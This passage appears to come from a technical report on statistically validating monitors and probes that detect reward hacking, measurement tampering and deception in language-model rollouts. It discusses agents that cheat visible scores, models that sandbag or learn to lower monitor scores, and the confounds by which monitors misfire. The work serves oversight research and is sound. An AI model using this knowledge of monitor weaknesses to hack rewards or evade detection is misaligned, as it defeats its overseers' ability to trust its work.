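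We can estimate the size of the resulting error by cutting the distribution at 1.75 times its mean and fitting a normal curve to each side. The lower part contains 83% of the scores and has a standard deviation of 0.47 times the overall mean, while the upper part has a standard deviation equal to the overall mean. Even this rough mixture, which EM would improve, fits better than the best single normal distribution by 0.16 nats per score, so each additional score raises Λ by about 0.33 on average.

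| Number of scores | Average Λ from the rough mixture | BIC's charge for the second component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 326 | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,260 | 27.6 |

More data strengthen the false conclusion that there are two populations, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the sample size while the penalty for extra parameters grows only with its logarithm. The bootstrap also rejects one component, because it draws all its simulated samples from a normal distribution. Held-out likelihood favors the mixture too, because two normal curves predict exponential scores better than one does.

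Heavy tails cause the same error. If scores are symmetric but extreme values are common, the best two-component fit may have a narrow component and a broad one with the same mean. No threshold can separate these components, because they are centered on the same score.

The same problem occurs with more than two components. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) studies Bayesian mixtures, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. When the component shape is exactly right, this probability concentrates on the true number as data accumulate. When the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number goes to zero, because the model keeps adding components to compensate. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) warns of the same problem for normal mixtures. It notes that researchers can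 know that real groups exist, as in recordings of several neurons at once, without knowing the shape of each group's distribution.

The remedy is to give the one-population explanation a fair chance, by comparing the mixture with a single distribution that can be skewed or heavy-tailed. A common choice is the skew-normal distribution, with density

(2/s) φ(z) Φ(αz), where z = (x − ξ)/s.

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point, ξ sets the location, and s sets the width. The parameter α controls the skew, and α = 0 gives an ordinary normal distribution. The skew-normal has three parameters, one more than the normal, and the two-component mixture has five.

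A skew-normal distribution may still not be flexible enough, because its skewness can't exceed about 1, while an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2. A gamma distribution is a better one-population model for scores bunched against 0, and a Student's t distribution is better for heavy tails. The bootstrap works with any of these models if the developer draws the simulated samples from the best-fitting one-population model and compares that model with the mixture in each sample.

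A flexible one-population model can also fit the scores well when a minority of rollouts misbehave. If 5% of rollouts misbehave and their scores average 2.5 standard deviations higher, the pooled scores have a skewness of about 0.45, which a skew-normal distribution can easily match. So when the one-population model fits better, the developer can't cite the fit as evidence of a second population, but some rollouts may still be misbehaving.

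### Double sequences of blue stragglers

Astronomers recently corrected this error in their own data. Blue stragglers are stars that look too hot and bright for their old star clusters. They probably gained mass late, either by colliding with another star or by drawing gas from a companion. In 2009 a team led by Francesco Ferraro reported that the blue stragglers in the cluster M30 formed two separate sequences on a plot of color against brightness, and proposed that one process produced each sequence. Reports of double sequences in other clusters followed. For NGC 362, a 2013 study found that two normal components fitted the stars significantly better than one.

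In *Revisiting the Evidence for Double Sequences of Blue Straggler Stars*, Kumawat, Heinke and colleagues (2026) examined 56 clusters with Hubble Space Telescope data. They measured each blue straggler's distance from a theoretical curve for young stars, once in ultraviolet colors and once in optical colors, which gave 112 sets of distances. They then applied the dip test and compared a mixture of two normal distributions with a single skew-normal distribution.

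For that comparison they used AICc, a criterion for small samples:

AICc = −2ℓ + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1),

where N is the number of stars. With 45 stars, the mixture's two extra parameters cost about 5 points. The difference in AICc between the models then gives an evidence ratio, exp(difference/2), which is above 1 when it favors the skewed single population.

The skewed single population was favored over the mixture in 94 of the 112 cases, and no dip test gave a p-value below 0.15. In the other 18 cases, the preference for the mixture was mostly weak and nearly always came from a small secondary peak of 5 to 10 stars, whereas the double sequences reported earlier contain roughly equal numbers of stars. The table gives the ultraviolet result, then the optical result, for the five clusters in the survey with earlier claims of a double sequence.

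| Cluster | Dip test p-value | Evidence ratio for one skewed population | Detection rate in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGC 362 | 0.50, 0.66 | 7.3, 8.6 | 100%, 100% |
| NGC 1261 | 0.71, 0.91 | 5.2, 0.4 | 72%, 100% |
| NGC 6752 | 0.16, 0.95 | 1.2, 222 | 25%, 98% |
| NGC 7078 | 0.64, 0.99 | 0.2, 276 | 1%, 100% |
| M30 | 0.48, 0.45 | 3.8, 94 | 80%, 100% |

The last column shows how often the dip test detected two sequences in simulated data. Kumawat and colleagues simulated two sharp sequences like those reported for M30 and blurred them by each cluster's measurement error. The ultraviolet p-value of 0.64 for NGC 7078 is almost no evidence against a double sequence, because the test would have missed one 99% of the time. The optical results are much stronger evidence, though real sequences have some width of their own and would be harder to detect than the simulated ones.

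For NGC 362, the earlier analysis had only shown that two normal components fit better than one. A single skewed population fit better than the same kind of mixture in both sets of colors. A mixture can also fit better without two groups when a single peak is broad with steep sides, because two components close together can imitate that shape. Kumawat and colleagues suspect that this happened in the ultraviolet fit for NGC 7078.

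M30 is less clear. The 2009 measurements still give a dip test p-value of about 0.004, and the skewed model's evidence ratio on them is only 1.2. But Ferraro's team originally reported a p-value of about 0.00001, which neither Kumawat and colleagues nor Ferraro could reproduce. Ferraro's reanalysis gave 0.0015. A separate processing of the same images gives 0.162, and the newer, more precise optical data give 0.45. Kumawat and colleagues conclude that the gap was probably a coincidence. A search of 56 clusters without double sequences would have an 8% chance of finding at least one p-value as low as 0.0015.

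We should also expect skew because blue stragglers start near a narrow line and become redder as they age, which produces a tail on one side. The result doesn't show that they all formed the same way, since collisions and mass transfer may produce stars whose colors overlap. Similarly, a skewed distribution of monitor scores may have an ordinary cause, such as a few unusually long solutions, and still include some hacks.

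### Measuring the error rate of a test

A developer can find out how often a method makes this error by running it on simulated data with a known answer. The most detailed example for language models comes from consciousness research. Neuroscientists who study how people hear faint sounds test whether brain responses vary by degree or fall into two states, one for each outcome of an all-or-none event, by fitting both kinds of model to the responses. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examined what happens when researchers apply this test to a language model.

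In the language-model version, a text contains between zero and eight clues about an unnamed concept, and a linear decoder, which works like a probe, turns the model's activations into one score. The audit simulated these scores instead of computing them from a real model's activations. Each dataset had 10,752 scores covering 64 concepts. In 12,000 datasets the scores were graded, meaning they varied along one continuum with no second population. In another 600, each score came from either a low or a high state, and more clues made the high state more likely.

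The models borrowed from the brain test wrongly found two states in 989 of the 12,000 graded datasets. All of these errors occurred in settings where the concepts differed from one another. In the setting where concepts differed most in how many clues they needed, the models found two states in 651 of 1,000 datasets and were inconclusive in the other 349, so they never gave the correct answer. The setting where concepts differed most in how widely their scores varied produced 337 errors, and a milder version of it produced the remaining one.

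The first kind of error is easy to reproduce. Suppose one concept needs two clues before its scores rise and another needs six. With four clues, the first concept's scores are high and the second's are low. A two-state model can describe this split, but the borrowed graded model can't, because it assumes the same turning point for every concept. Prompts of different difficulty could split a monitor's scores in the same way.

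van Rooyen then adapted the procedure. It gave the graded explanation four models to draw on, including versions in which concepts have different turning points, concepts have different spreads, or scores are skewed. The two-state explanation also had four models. The procedure fitted all eight to most of the concepts, chose the best of each kind by cross-validation within those concepts, and compared the two winners on concepts it had held out. It resampled the concepts 2,000 times to obtain a 95% interval for the difference in nats per score, and reported two states only if the whole interval favored them.

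The audit also ran two standard methods on the same simulated data, at three intermediate numbers of clues. One was the dip test. The other compared a two-component normal mixture with a single normal distribution, and counted as finding two states if the mixture's BIC was better by more than 10 points at any of the three clue counts.

| Method | Graded datasets misread as two-state (of 12,000) | Two-state datasets detected (of 600) |
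|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture with BIC | 5,577 (46%) | 412 (69%) |
| Dip test | 0 | 18 (3%) |
| Adapted procedure | 0 | 599 (99.8%) |

The BIC errors came from six settings in which the concepts differed or the scores were skewed. The percentages depend on the settings van Rooyen chose, so they aren't general error rates. But on plausible data like these, a developer who relied on BIC would often find a second population that didn't exist, and one who relied on the dip test would almost always miss a real one.

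Pooling scores from different people can make a two-component fit look better even without two populations. In the audit's simulated brain recordings, each dataset had 20 people whose responses were graded, with no extra variation from trial to trial, yet the two-component fit had the better BIC in 90 of 100 datasets. The people had different noise levels, which gave their pooled scores heavy tails. Dividing each person's scores by that person's noise level removed all 90 errors. The dip test did not detect two peaks in any of the two-state brain datasets. In the two-state datasets based directly on the fitted models, the components were at most about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, too close to form two peaks.

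The adapted procedure isn't ready for use either. Its 95% interval should contain the procedure's own average result in about 95% of datasets, but it did so in fewer than 90% at six of the twelve graded settings, and in only 22% at the worst. The intervals are too narrow, which makes the procedure overconfident. This caused no false findings in the audit because every graded dataset favored the graded explanation by a clear margin, so counting wrong decisions alone would not have revealed the flaw. It could cause false findings in closer cases.

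The score of 0 in 12,000 also came from favorable conditions. All the graded datasets came from the same family of models that the adapted procedure fits. Only its graded models allowed for concepts with different spreads, which put the two-state models at a disadvantage on some of the data. The two-state datasets were easy to detect, so the audit doesn't show where detection begins to fail. On brain data, a related procedure found no two-state pattern in simulated graded sets, but it did find that pattern in 12 of 100 sets that van Rooyen built by resampling real recordings. Nobody knows whether the resampled sets contain two states, so those 12 results could reflect real states or a feature that the models lack.

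Before using a mixture test on monitor scores, a developer should measure its error rates on simulated scores that resemble the real ones. The simulated scores should have the same number of prompts, responses per prompt, skew and rounding, and similar differences between prompts. Some simulations should contain a single population, to count false findings, and others should include a second group of a plausible size, to count misses. If R single-population simulations produce no false findings, the true false-finding rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/R) at 95% confidence, which is about 3% after 100 simulations and 0.3% after 1,000.

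### A threshold from a mixture fit

Mixture fitting can work well when two populations are known to exist and the task is only to place a threshold between them. For example, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system makes several measurements falsely indicate that a task succeeded.

In one of their datasets, short Python programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond, one of them by testing whether the vault's printed description mentions it. Some programs remove the diamond and alter the vault so that all three measurements still indicate a diamond. The experimenters trained probes to tell these fake successes from real ones without labels for the fakes. They trained one probe using programs whose measurements disagreed, which suggests a failed attempt at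 tampering. The two best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91.

Roger and colleagues fitted two normal components to the scores of all programs whose measurements reported success. They treated the lower component as fake successes and the upper one as real, then chose thresholds meant to let through 5% of the fakes. According to the true labels, the thresholds let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

This is a good result for a method that used no labels to set the threshold, but the conditions helped. The experimenters had built both populations into the data, so the fit didn't have to show that tampering existed, and fakes made up at least a fifth of the apparent successes. Early in training, when perhaps one rollout in a thousand is a hack, the lower component would more likely fit some variation among honest rollouts.

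The two percentages also count only the fakes that get through. If both groups' scores were normal with equal standard deviations, probes with these AUROCs would have to reject about 38% and 47% of real successes to let so few fakes through. That would be too many if training needed most of the honest rollouts, but some gates can tolerate it. Roger and colleagues argue that wrongly giving a low reward to correct code is less harmful than rewarding code that only appears correct.

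Roger and colleagues warned that the method might be harder to use on real data, because real and fake successes could each form several clusters of scores. Wang and colleagues later ran into a version of this problem when a third cluster appeared among their gradient fingerprints.

The 2023 datasets were also fixed, so no model was learning to evade the probes. Wong and colleagues have since trained a model against its monitors, but they set their thresholds from honest validation examples rather than a mixture fit. Their results therefore don't show whether a threshold like the one in the diamond experiment would keep working during training. If a model learns to lower its monitor scores, the score distribution changes, so the developer would have to refit the two components and check the new threshold against fresh labels.

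## When are two real groups not honest and misbehaving?

A batch of scores can contain two real groups that have little to do with misbehavior. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found an example inside Gemma 4 31B. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In a later step, it saw each answer again and either committed to it or abstained by replacing it with "I don't know". Kumaran trained a probe to predict this decision from activations recorded just after the original answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining.

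The cases formed two groups along the probe's direction. The dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.000001), a two-component mixture fit better than a single normal distribution by 348 BIC points, and its components were 3.06 standard deviations apart. The smaller component held 15.7% of the cases, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%.

A developer could not isolate the wrong answers by selecting the smaller group, the answers the model withheld, because about 53% of those were correct, compared with 59% of the answers it committed to. The model abstained from 14.1% of its correct answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. The direction that best predicted correctness was almost at right angles to the one that predicted the decision to abstain.

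The gap between the groups may be smaller than it looks, because Kumaran trained the direction to separate them. The probe's AUROC on held-out cases was 0.94, which implies a separation of 2.2 rather than 3.06 if both groups are normal with equal spread. The reported dip of 0.13 is also puzzling, because two single-peaked groups of these sizes can't produce a dip much above 0.08 (half the smaller group's share). But a second model, Gemma 3 27B, also had two groups that matched its decisions to commit or abstain, so it is fairly clear what the groups represent.

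### Task and prompt type

Many monitors give higher scores on some tasks than on others. Suppose a batch contains 100 database solutions, 80 of them hacks, and 100 text-processing solutions, 20 of them hacks. Every database solution scores above every text-processing solution, and within each task the scores are unrelated to hacking.

- In 64% of the pairs of a hack and an honest solution, the hack is from the database task and the honest solution is from the other, so the hack scores higher.
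- In 32% of the pairs, both are from the same task, and the hack scores higher half the time.
- In the remaining 4%, the hack scores lower.

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although it is 0.5 within each task. With a threshold between the tasks, a screening gate would drop every database solution, honest or not. A penalty under GRPO would have no effect, because if all the responses to a prompt lose the same amount of reward, their average falls by that amount too, so their advantages don't change.

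The check is to compare hacks only with honest responses to the same prompt, so that the prompt's wording can't explain a difference between them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to collect such pairs. The experimenters chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it toward a different answer. They counted a response as deceptive if the model switched. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times and got both honest and deceptive responses to between 197 and 601 questions per model.

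Instructions are a common source of misleading groups because experimenters often produce deceptive examples by telling a model to deceive. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes were applied to activations from inserted text that made no claim, and so could not be a lie, yet they still separated the different instructions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their deception probes' performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. They concluded that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but probes that detected only the instruction could produce the same result.

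Even probes for the same concept can depend on the wording of the prompts used to build them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) built directions meant to show whether a prompt announces an evaluation. Directions built from different wordings were much less alike than directions built from different examples with the same wording. A developer should therefore train a probe on several wordings and test it on one not in the training data.

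A judge's scores can also depend on whether an agent was told to hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) used transcripts of agents working on command-line tasks, with some agents instructed to hack. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents that were told to hack but whose runs did not count as hacks, and 0.05 to agents that were never told to. Some of the first group may have tried to hack and failed, so part of the suspicion may be justified. The judge's AUROC of 0.951 excludes that group. A fairer test includes agents that were told to hack but solved the task honestly, so that the instruction no longer reveals the label.

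### Length, format and data source

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one probe this way, then tested it on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on casual dialogue from an evaluation dataset. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.

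| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the usual probe | Called "evaluation" by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from an evaluation dataset | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original requests a median of 113, so Devbunova ruled out length as the explanation by drawing equal numbers of both from each of 30 length ranges. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, which rules out formality.

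The second probe's results are less conclusive. All the casual evaluation prompts came from one dataset, and the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognize each source. Training the probe without one source and then testing it on that source would show whether it had.

When matching would discard too many rollouts, a developer can regress out length and source instead, by fitting a line that predicts the score from length, with a separate constant for each source, and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose honest scores rise by 0.1 for every 100 extra tokens, and hacks are typically 300 tokens longer. Length alone would make the hacks score 0.3 higher, so if they actually score 0.8 higher, a difference of 0.5 remains.

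The line relating score to length should be fitted to honest rollouts only. If hacks are longer and also score higher for other reasons, a line fitted to all the rollouts is too steep, and subtracting it removes part of the real signal. Subtracting a straight line also leaves any nonlinear effect of length in the scores.

Kumaran tested what a model's stated confidence measures by using regression to remove the part predictable from the probability the model had assigned to its answer. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the model would abstain, but 0.49, about chance, for whether the answer was correct. A developer can apply the same method to a monitor's score and check whether what remains after the regression still predicts misbehavior or only the factor behind a competing explanation.

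It also helps to compare the monitor with a simple classifier that uses only length, source and word counts. In Belenky and colleagues' data, a classifier that counted words in an agent's first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97 when the instruction to hack was still visible. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* reports a nearly perfect probe for a small model that learned to exploit a flawed math checker. The model hacked the checker by copying a value from the prompt, so a simple text search worked about as well as the probe. The probe did separate hacks from honest answers, but its high AUROC wasn't evidence that it could detect less obvious misbehavior.

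### Writing style

Belenky and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn each transcript into a list of 128 numbers, then applied a linear probe to those numbers. The probe's AUROC was 0.947, and it caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. When they removed the agent's written reasoning and left the commands and terminal output, the AUROC fell to 0.621 and the share of hacks caught fell to 8.5%.

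Part of this drop occurred because the network had never trained on transcripts without reasoning. A new network trained on such transcripts reached 0.763 and detected 23% of hacks. Its AUROC on a test sample was 0.72 both overall and within tasks, so differences between tasks didn't explain its performance. The commands therefore contain some evidence of hacking, but the original detector depended heavily on the text.

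That isn't necessarily a flaw, since an agent may describe its hack in its reasoning. But when the dataset was built, a language model rewrote the hacking agents' messages to remove references to their instructions, while the honest transcripts kept their original wording. The detector may have partly learned the rewriter's style. Passing the honest transcripts through the same rewriter would test this.

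Belenky and colleagues tested a different kind of rewriting. They had a language model rephrase the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged. The detector still caught 23 of them, but the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.62. Removing the markers that separate commands from other text had little effect, lowering the AUROC by at most 0.005.

### Token position

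A probe can read any token of a response, and the activations at each token reflect the text before it. Near the start they mostly reflect the prompt, while near the end they may reflect how the response finishes. Kumaran's probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.94 just after the answer. Some of the difference between the groups therefore came from the questions. A developer can check for this by training a probe on the last token of the prompt. If that probe separates the groups, the response can't be the only cause of the difference between them.

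Changing which tokens a probe averages over can reverse a result. In a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a researcher trained deception probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, including some in which the model deliberately underperformed. The experiment reused datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues but used different probes, so it did not replicate their detector. One probe averaged over the whole response and another over the last four tokens. The researcher also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer.

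| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence improved the ranking with one average and worsened it with the other. It also removed most of the original response, so the experiment can't show whether format, length or lost content was responsible. Data source is another possible explanation, because predicting from only the dataset each question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. A developer should choose the tokens on separate data, fix the choice before testing, and report how much the result changes with other reasonable choices.

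### Honest failure mistaken for cheating

Hacks and honest failures can look alike because both can give unfinished work a high visible score. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, an agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Three scripted episodes show the problem.

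| Episode | Visible score | True progress | Visible score after undoing any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted all six orders but made errors in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders and removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last column separates the honest failure from the cheating. A program fills in that column by replaying the actions, restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported completion marks, and recalculating the score. This also provides a label that doesn't depend on the monitor.

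The study compared exploits with matched honest failures, whose visible score also exceeded true progress. The judge with 8 billion parameters separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.64, and changing its prompt mostly replaced missed exploits with false alarms. On the same inputs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 of the 14 exploits and flagged one of the 35 honest failures. Its AUROC was 0.80, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.66 to 0.93, because there were so few exploits.

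The comparison should also include honest successes. In a second set of episodes, the smaller judge flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of the honest failures had a visible score below true progress, so an inflated score can't explain the false alarms. The judge seems to have flagged a lot of ordinary work, somewhat more often when the task had gone wrong.

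A monitor can also separate the two groups cleanly for the wrong reason. In another exploit, the agent added easy extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. The smaller judge flagged all 25 of these episodes and none of 25 honest failures, but all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders. It may have been responding to any change in the list. A developer could test this with honest episodes in which the agent changes the list for a legitimate reason. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but flagged none of the episodes.

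### Comparing with a model trained without the loophole

Reinforcement learning changes a model's responses in many ways even when there is no loophole. A second group of scores that appears during training might come from longer solutions or a new coding style. A developer can check by training a second copy of the model on the same tasks with the loophole closed, then scoring both models' responses to the same prompts. If the group appears in both models' scores, hacking probably isn't the cause.

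*Steering RL Training* provides such a pair of models. The model trained with the loophole open hacked about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for the model trained with it closed. In another 14% of its responses, the model trained with the loophole open solved the problem correctly but also defined its own test function. A group found only in this model's responses could therefore include correct solutions, so the developer still needs labels for individual responses.

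The model trained without the loophole may not be entirely honest either. It solved fewer problems than models trained with the loophole and a perfect monitor. One explanation the experimenters considered, but did not test, is that similar attempts occur even without a loophole, under function names that would be hard to search for.

### Why eight rollouts of one prompt are not eight independent scores

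The eight responses to a prompt share its difficulty, format and subject, so their scores tend to be similar. Treating those scores as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two rollouts of the same prompt. With eight rollouts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5. For estimating an average score, 800 rollouts from 100 prompts are then worth about 178 independent ones. If ρ were 0 they would be worth 800, and if ρ were 1 they would be worth only 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average that makes the same adjustment from the data, without a separate estimate of ρ.

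An AUROC needs a different method. The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual observations. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated tests on the same animals, warns that the resulting intervals can miss the true value too often. The solution is to resample whole groups. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* does this for patients who each provided several samples, and the same procedure works for prompts:

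1. From 100 prompts, draw 100 at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Include all eight rollouts of each prompt drawn. If a prompt comes up twice, include its rollouts twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the new sample, comparing rollouts only within prompts if that is the measure of interest.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The software package *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups. If several prompts are variations of one task, the developer should resample tasks and keep each task's prompts together. *Hacking or Just Failing?* resampled its base scenarios for this reason. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for standard errors of this kind, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that they can be unreliable in small samples.

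Tests for two peaks can also be misled when many rollouts share a prompt. The dip test compares the scores with independent simulated ones, so 800 rollouts from four prompts can produce a tiny p-value just because the prompts have different average scores. Van Rooyen's simulations showed a similar error with mixture fits. One remedy is to draw a single rollout from each prompt, run the test, and repeat with other draws to see whether the result is stable. This removes the dependence between rollouts, but the two peaks could still come from two kinds of prompt.

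To look for groups within prompts, a developer can subtract each prompt's average score before running the test. This can hide hacks when they are common. Suppose honest rollouts score 0 and hacks score 4. If one of eight rollouts is a hack, the adjusted scores are 3.5 for the hack and −0.5 for the others. If all eight are hacks, every adjusted score is 0, the same as for a prompt with no hacks. The developer can avoid this by instead subtracting the average score that a model trained without the loophole gets on the same prompt, as long as that model's responses are otherwise similar.

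## How many scores and how many labels are needed?

A developer may need thousands of unlabeled scores to detect a second population that overlaps the first, but a few dozen labels can be enough to show that the same monitor ranks misbehavior better than chance. Setting a strict threshold usually takes hundreds or thousands of honest rollouts. The exact numbers depend on how far apart the groups are, their sizes, and the desired power, which is the probability that a test detects a real difference and is commonly set at 80%.

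### Scores needed to find two peaks

With 200 scores, the dip test nearly always detected two equal, well-separated groups, but it detected a narrow and a broad peak only half the time. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues also ran the tests on smaller samples. The table shows how often each test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak at the 5% level, out of 500 simulated samples.

| Distribution | Scores | Dip test | Silverman, original | Silverman, Hall and York |
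|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal, well-separated groups | 100 | 95% | 6% | 100% |
| One narrow and one broad peak | 50 | 12% | 0% | 17% |
| One narrow and one broad peak | 100 | 35% | 0% | 64% |
| Distant group of 5% | 50 | 0.4% | 0% | 86% |
| Distant group of 5% | 100 | 0% | 0.4% | 100% |

The Hall and York version again benefited from an interval fixed in advance. More scores helped the dip test with the narrow and broad peaks, but not with the distant 5% group, whose dip is too small to detect at these sample sizes.

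The dip test needs more scores as two groups move closer together, and a rough calculation shows how quickly that number grows. With n scores, the 5% cutoff for the dip is about 0.48/√n, which is 0.034 for 200 scores. The table gives the n at which this cutoff equals the true dip of a distribution made of two equal normal groups.

| Separation | True dip | Scores at which the dip reaches the cutoff |
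|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0045 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 850 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 110 |
| 6 | 0.093 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 15 |

Sampling noise tends to push the dip upward, so the test can succeed with somewhat fewer scores, but this effect is far smaller than the differences between the rows. A simulation by Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2020), in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, fits the pattern. They drew 15,500 scores from each of two normal groups and moved the groups apart in small steps. Two peaks exist as soon as the separation exceeds 2, but the dip test typically became significant only at about 2.4. At separations between these values, even 31,000 scores were not enough to detect the shallow valley between the peaks reliably.

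### The dip test with 10 or 16 observations

Pant and Yu (2026) accept far fewer observations for the dip test. Their paper, *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describes environments for training agents that both cooperate and compete. They train each algorithm several times with different random seeds, and sometimes the final returns seem to form two clusters. They require a dip test with a p-value below 0.05 before they write that an algorithm converges to two different outcomes. They call the test "usable" with at least 10 observations and "comfortable" with at least 16.

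They applied the rule to three algorithms with 16 returns each. In the pooled data, the returns appeared to form a low cluster between about 2,500 and 3,400 and a high cluster between about 42,000 and 117,000. The test rejected a single peak for two of the algorithms (p = 0.0036 and p = 0.0050), so 16 observations can be enough when the gap is this large. The third algorithm's returns also looked like two clusters, but the test did not reject a single peak (p = 0.349).

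The power figures don't support using the rule for monitor scores. With 16 observations, two equal normal groups must be roughly 8 standard deviations apart for the true dip to reach the cutoff. A monitor with that separation would almost never rank an honest rollout above a misbehaving one. The dip also can't much exceed half the smaller group's share, so a group of three among 16 observations would go undetected however far it was from the rest. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found power of only 12% with 50 observations from the narrow and broad peaks, and 9% for a broad group with a narrow group, making up 25% of the total, on its upper side.

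Di Martino and colleagues report high detection rates for the dip test on small samples, but only for groups that were far apart. With 20 to 50 observations, the test detected two groups in 97% of samples from one mixture and 99% from another. The groups in these mixtures were 8 and 12 standard deviations apart. They calibrated their own cutoff only for samples of at least 20, because results from smaller samples were unstable.

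Pant and Yu's rule prevents a claim of two clusters when the evidence is weak. But when the third algorithm's returns fail the test, they describe them as "high-variance unimodal", and a p-value of 0.349 from 16 observations can't establish that there is only one peak. Those 16 observations also pool returns from different reward settings, so even a significant result could reflect a difference between the settings. Ten or 16 observations are only enough to detect a huge gap between two sizable groups.

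### Scores needed to find overlapping populations

If two populations form a single peak, a developer has to use a test that compares a one-component fit with a two-component fit. *Power to detect normal mixtures* (Thode, 2008) compared such tests across the full range of group sizes. When the smaller group made up more than 35% of the observations, the Engelman–Hartigan test was the most powerful. It finds the best place to split the scores, much as Otsu's method does, but then compares the split with those that a single normal population would produce. When the smaller group made up less than 15%, a test of skewness was among the most powerful. Between 15% and 35%, the likelihood ratio test was the most powerful.

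The likelihood ratio test is a reasonable choice when the developer doesn't know the base rate. Whenever the best test had at least 50% power, the likelihood ratio test had more than 50% and was within 15 percentage points of the best. In theory, it is slower to detect small differences than tests based on variance or similar summaries if the components' means can take any value. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) explains that the statistic then grows without limit as the sample grows, even when there is only one population, so the cutoff must rise too. In the paper's simulations, however, the loss of power was modest at ordinary sample sizes.

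A method can be sensitive simply because it nearly always finds two groups. In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) ran 1,760 simulations with 250 to 2,000 observations each, varying the distance between two groups, their shares and the skew. One of the methods they tested, a comparison based on AIC, classified nearly all the distributions as bimodal. AIC's penalty is 2 points per parameter regardless of sample size. A second normal component adds three parameters, so it raises the penalty by only 6 points, compared with 20.7 under BIC for 1,000 scores.

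### One monitor, with and without labels

If half of the rollouts in a batch misbehave, both groups' scores are normal with equal standard deviations, and the monitor's AUROC is 0.775, the two means are √2 × z(0.775) = 1.07 standard deviations apart. That is too close to produce two peaks, so the dip test can't find two however much data there is. The developer can still use the kurtosis of the pooled scores to check whether they are flatter than a normal distribution.

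The excess kurtosis is the difference from a normal distribution's value of 3. For an equal mixture with separation d, it is

excess kurtosis = −2a⁴ / (1 + a²)², where a = d/2.

Here a is 0.534, so the excess is −0.163/1.652 = −0.099. The standard error of the kurtosis in a sample of n normal scores is about √(24/n). For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the excess must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

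n = 24 × (2.80 / 0.099)² ≈ 19,000.

With labels, the developer can test directly whether misbehaving rollouts score higher. An approximate formula for the standard rank test, with equal numbers in each class, is

n per class = 2.80² / (6 × (AUROC − 0.5)²) = 7.85 / (6 × 0.0756) ≈ 17.

So about 34 labeled rollouts can be enough to validate the monitor. Even 19,000 unlabeled scores can't validate it, because a significant kurtosis test wouldn't show which rollouts misbehaved. The table repeats these rough calculations for better monitors.

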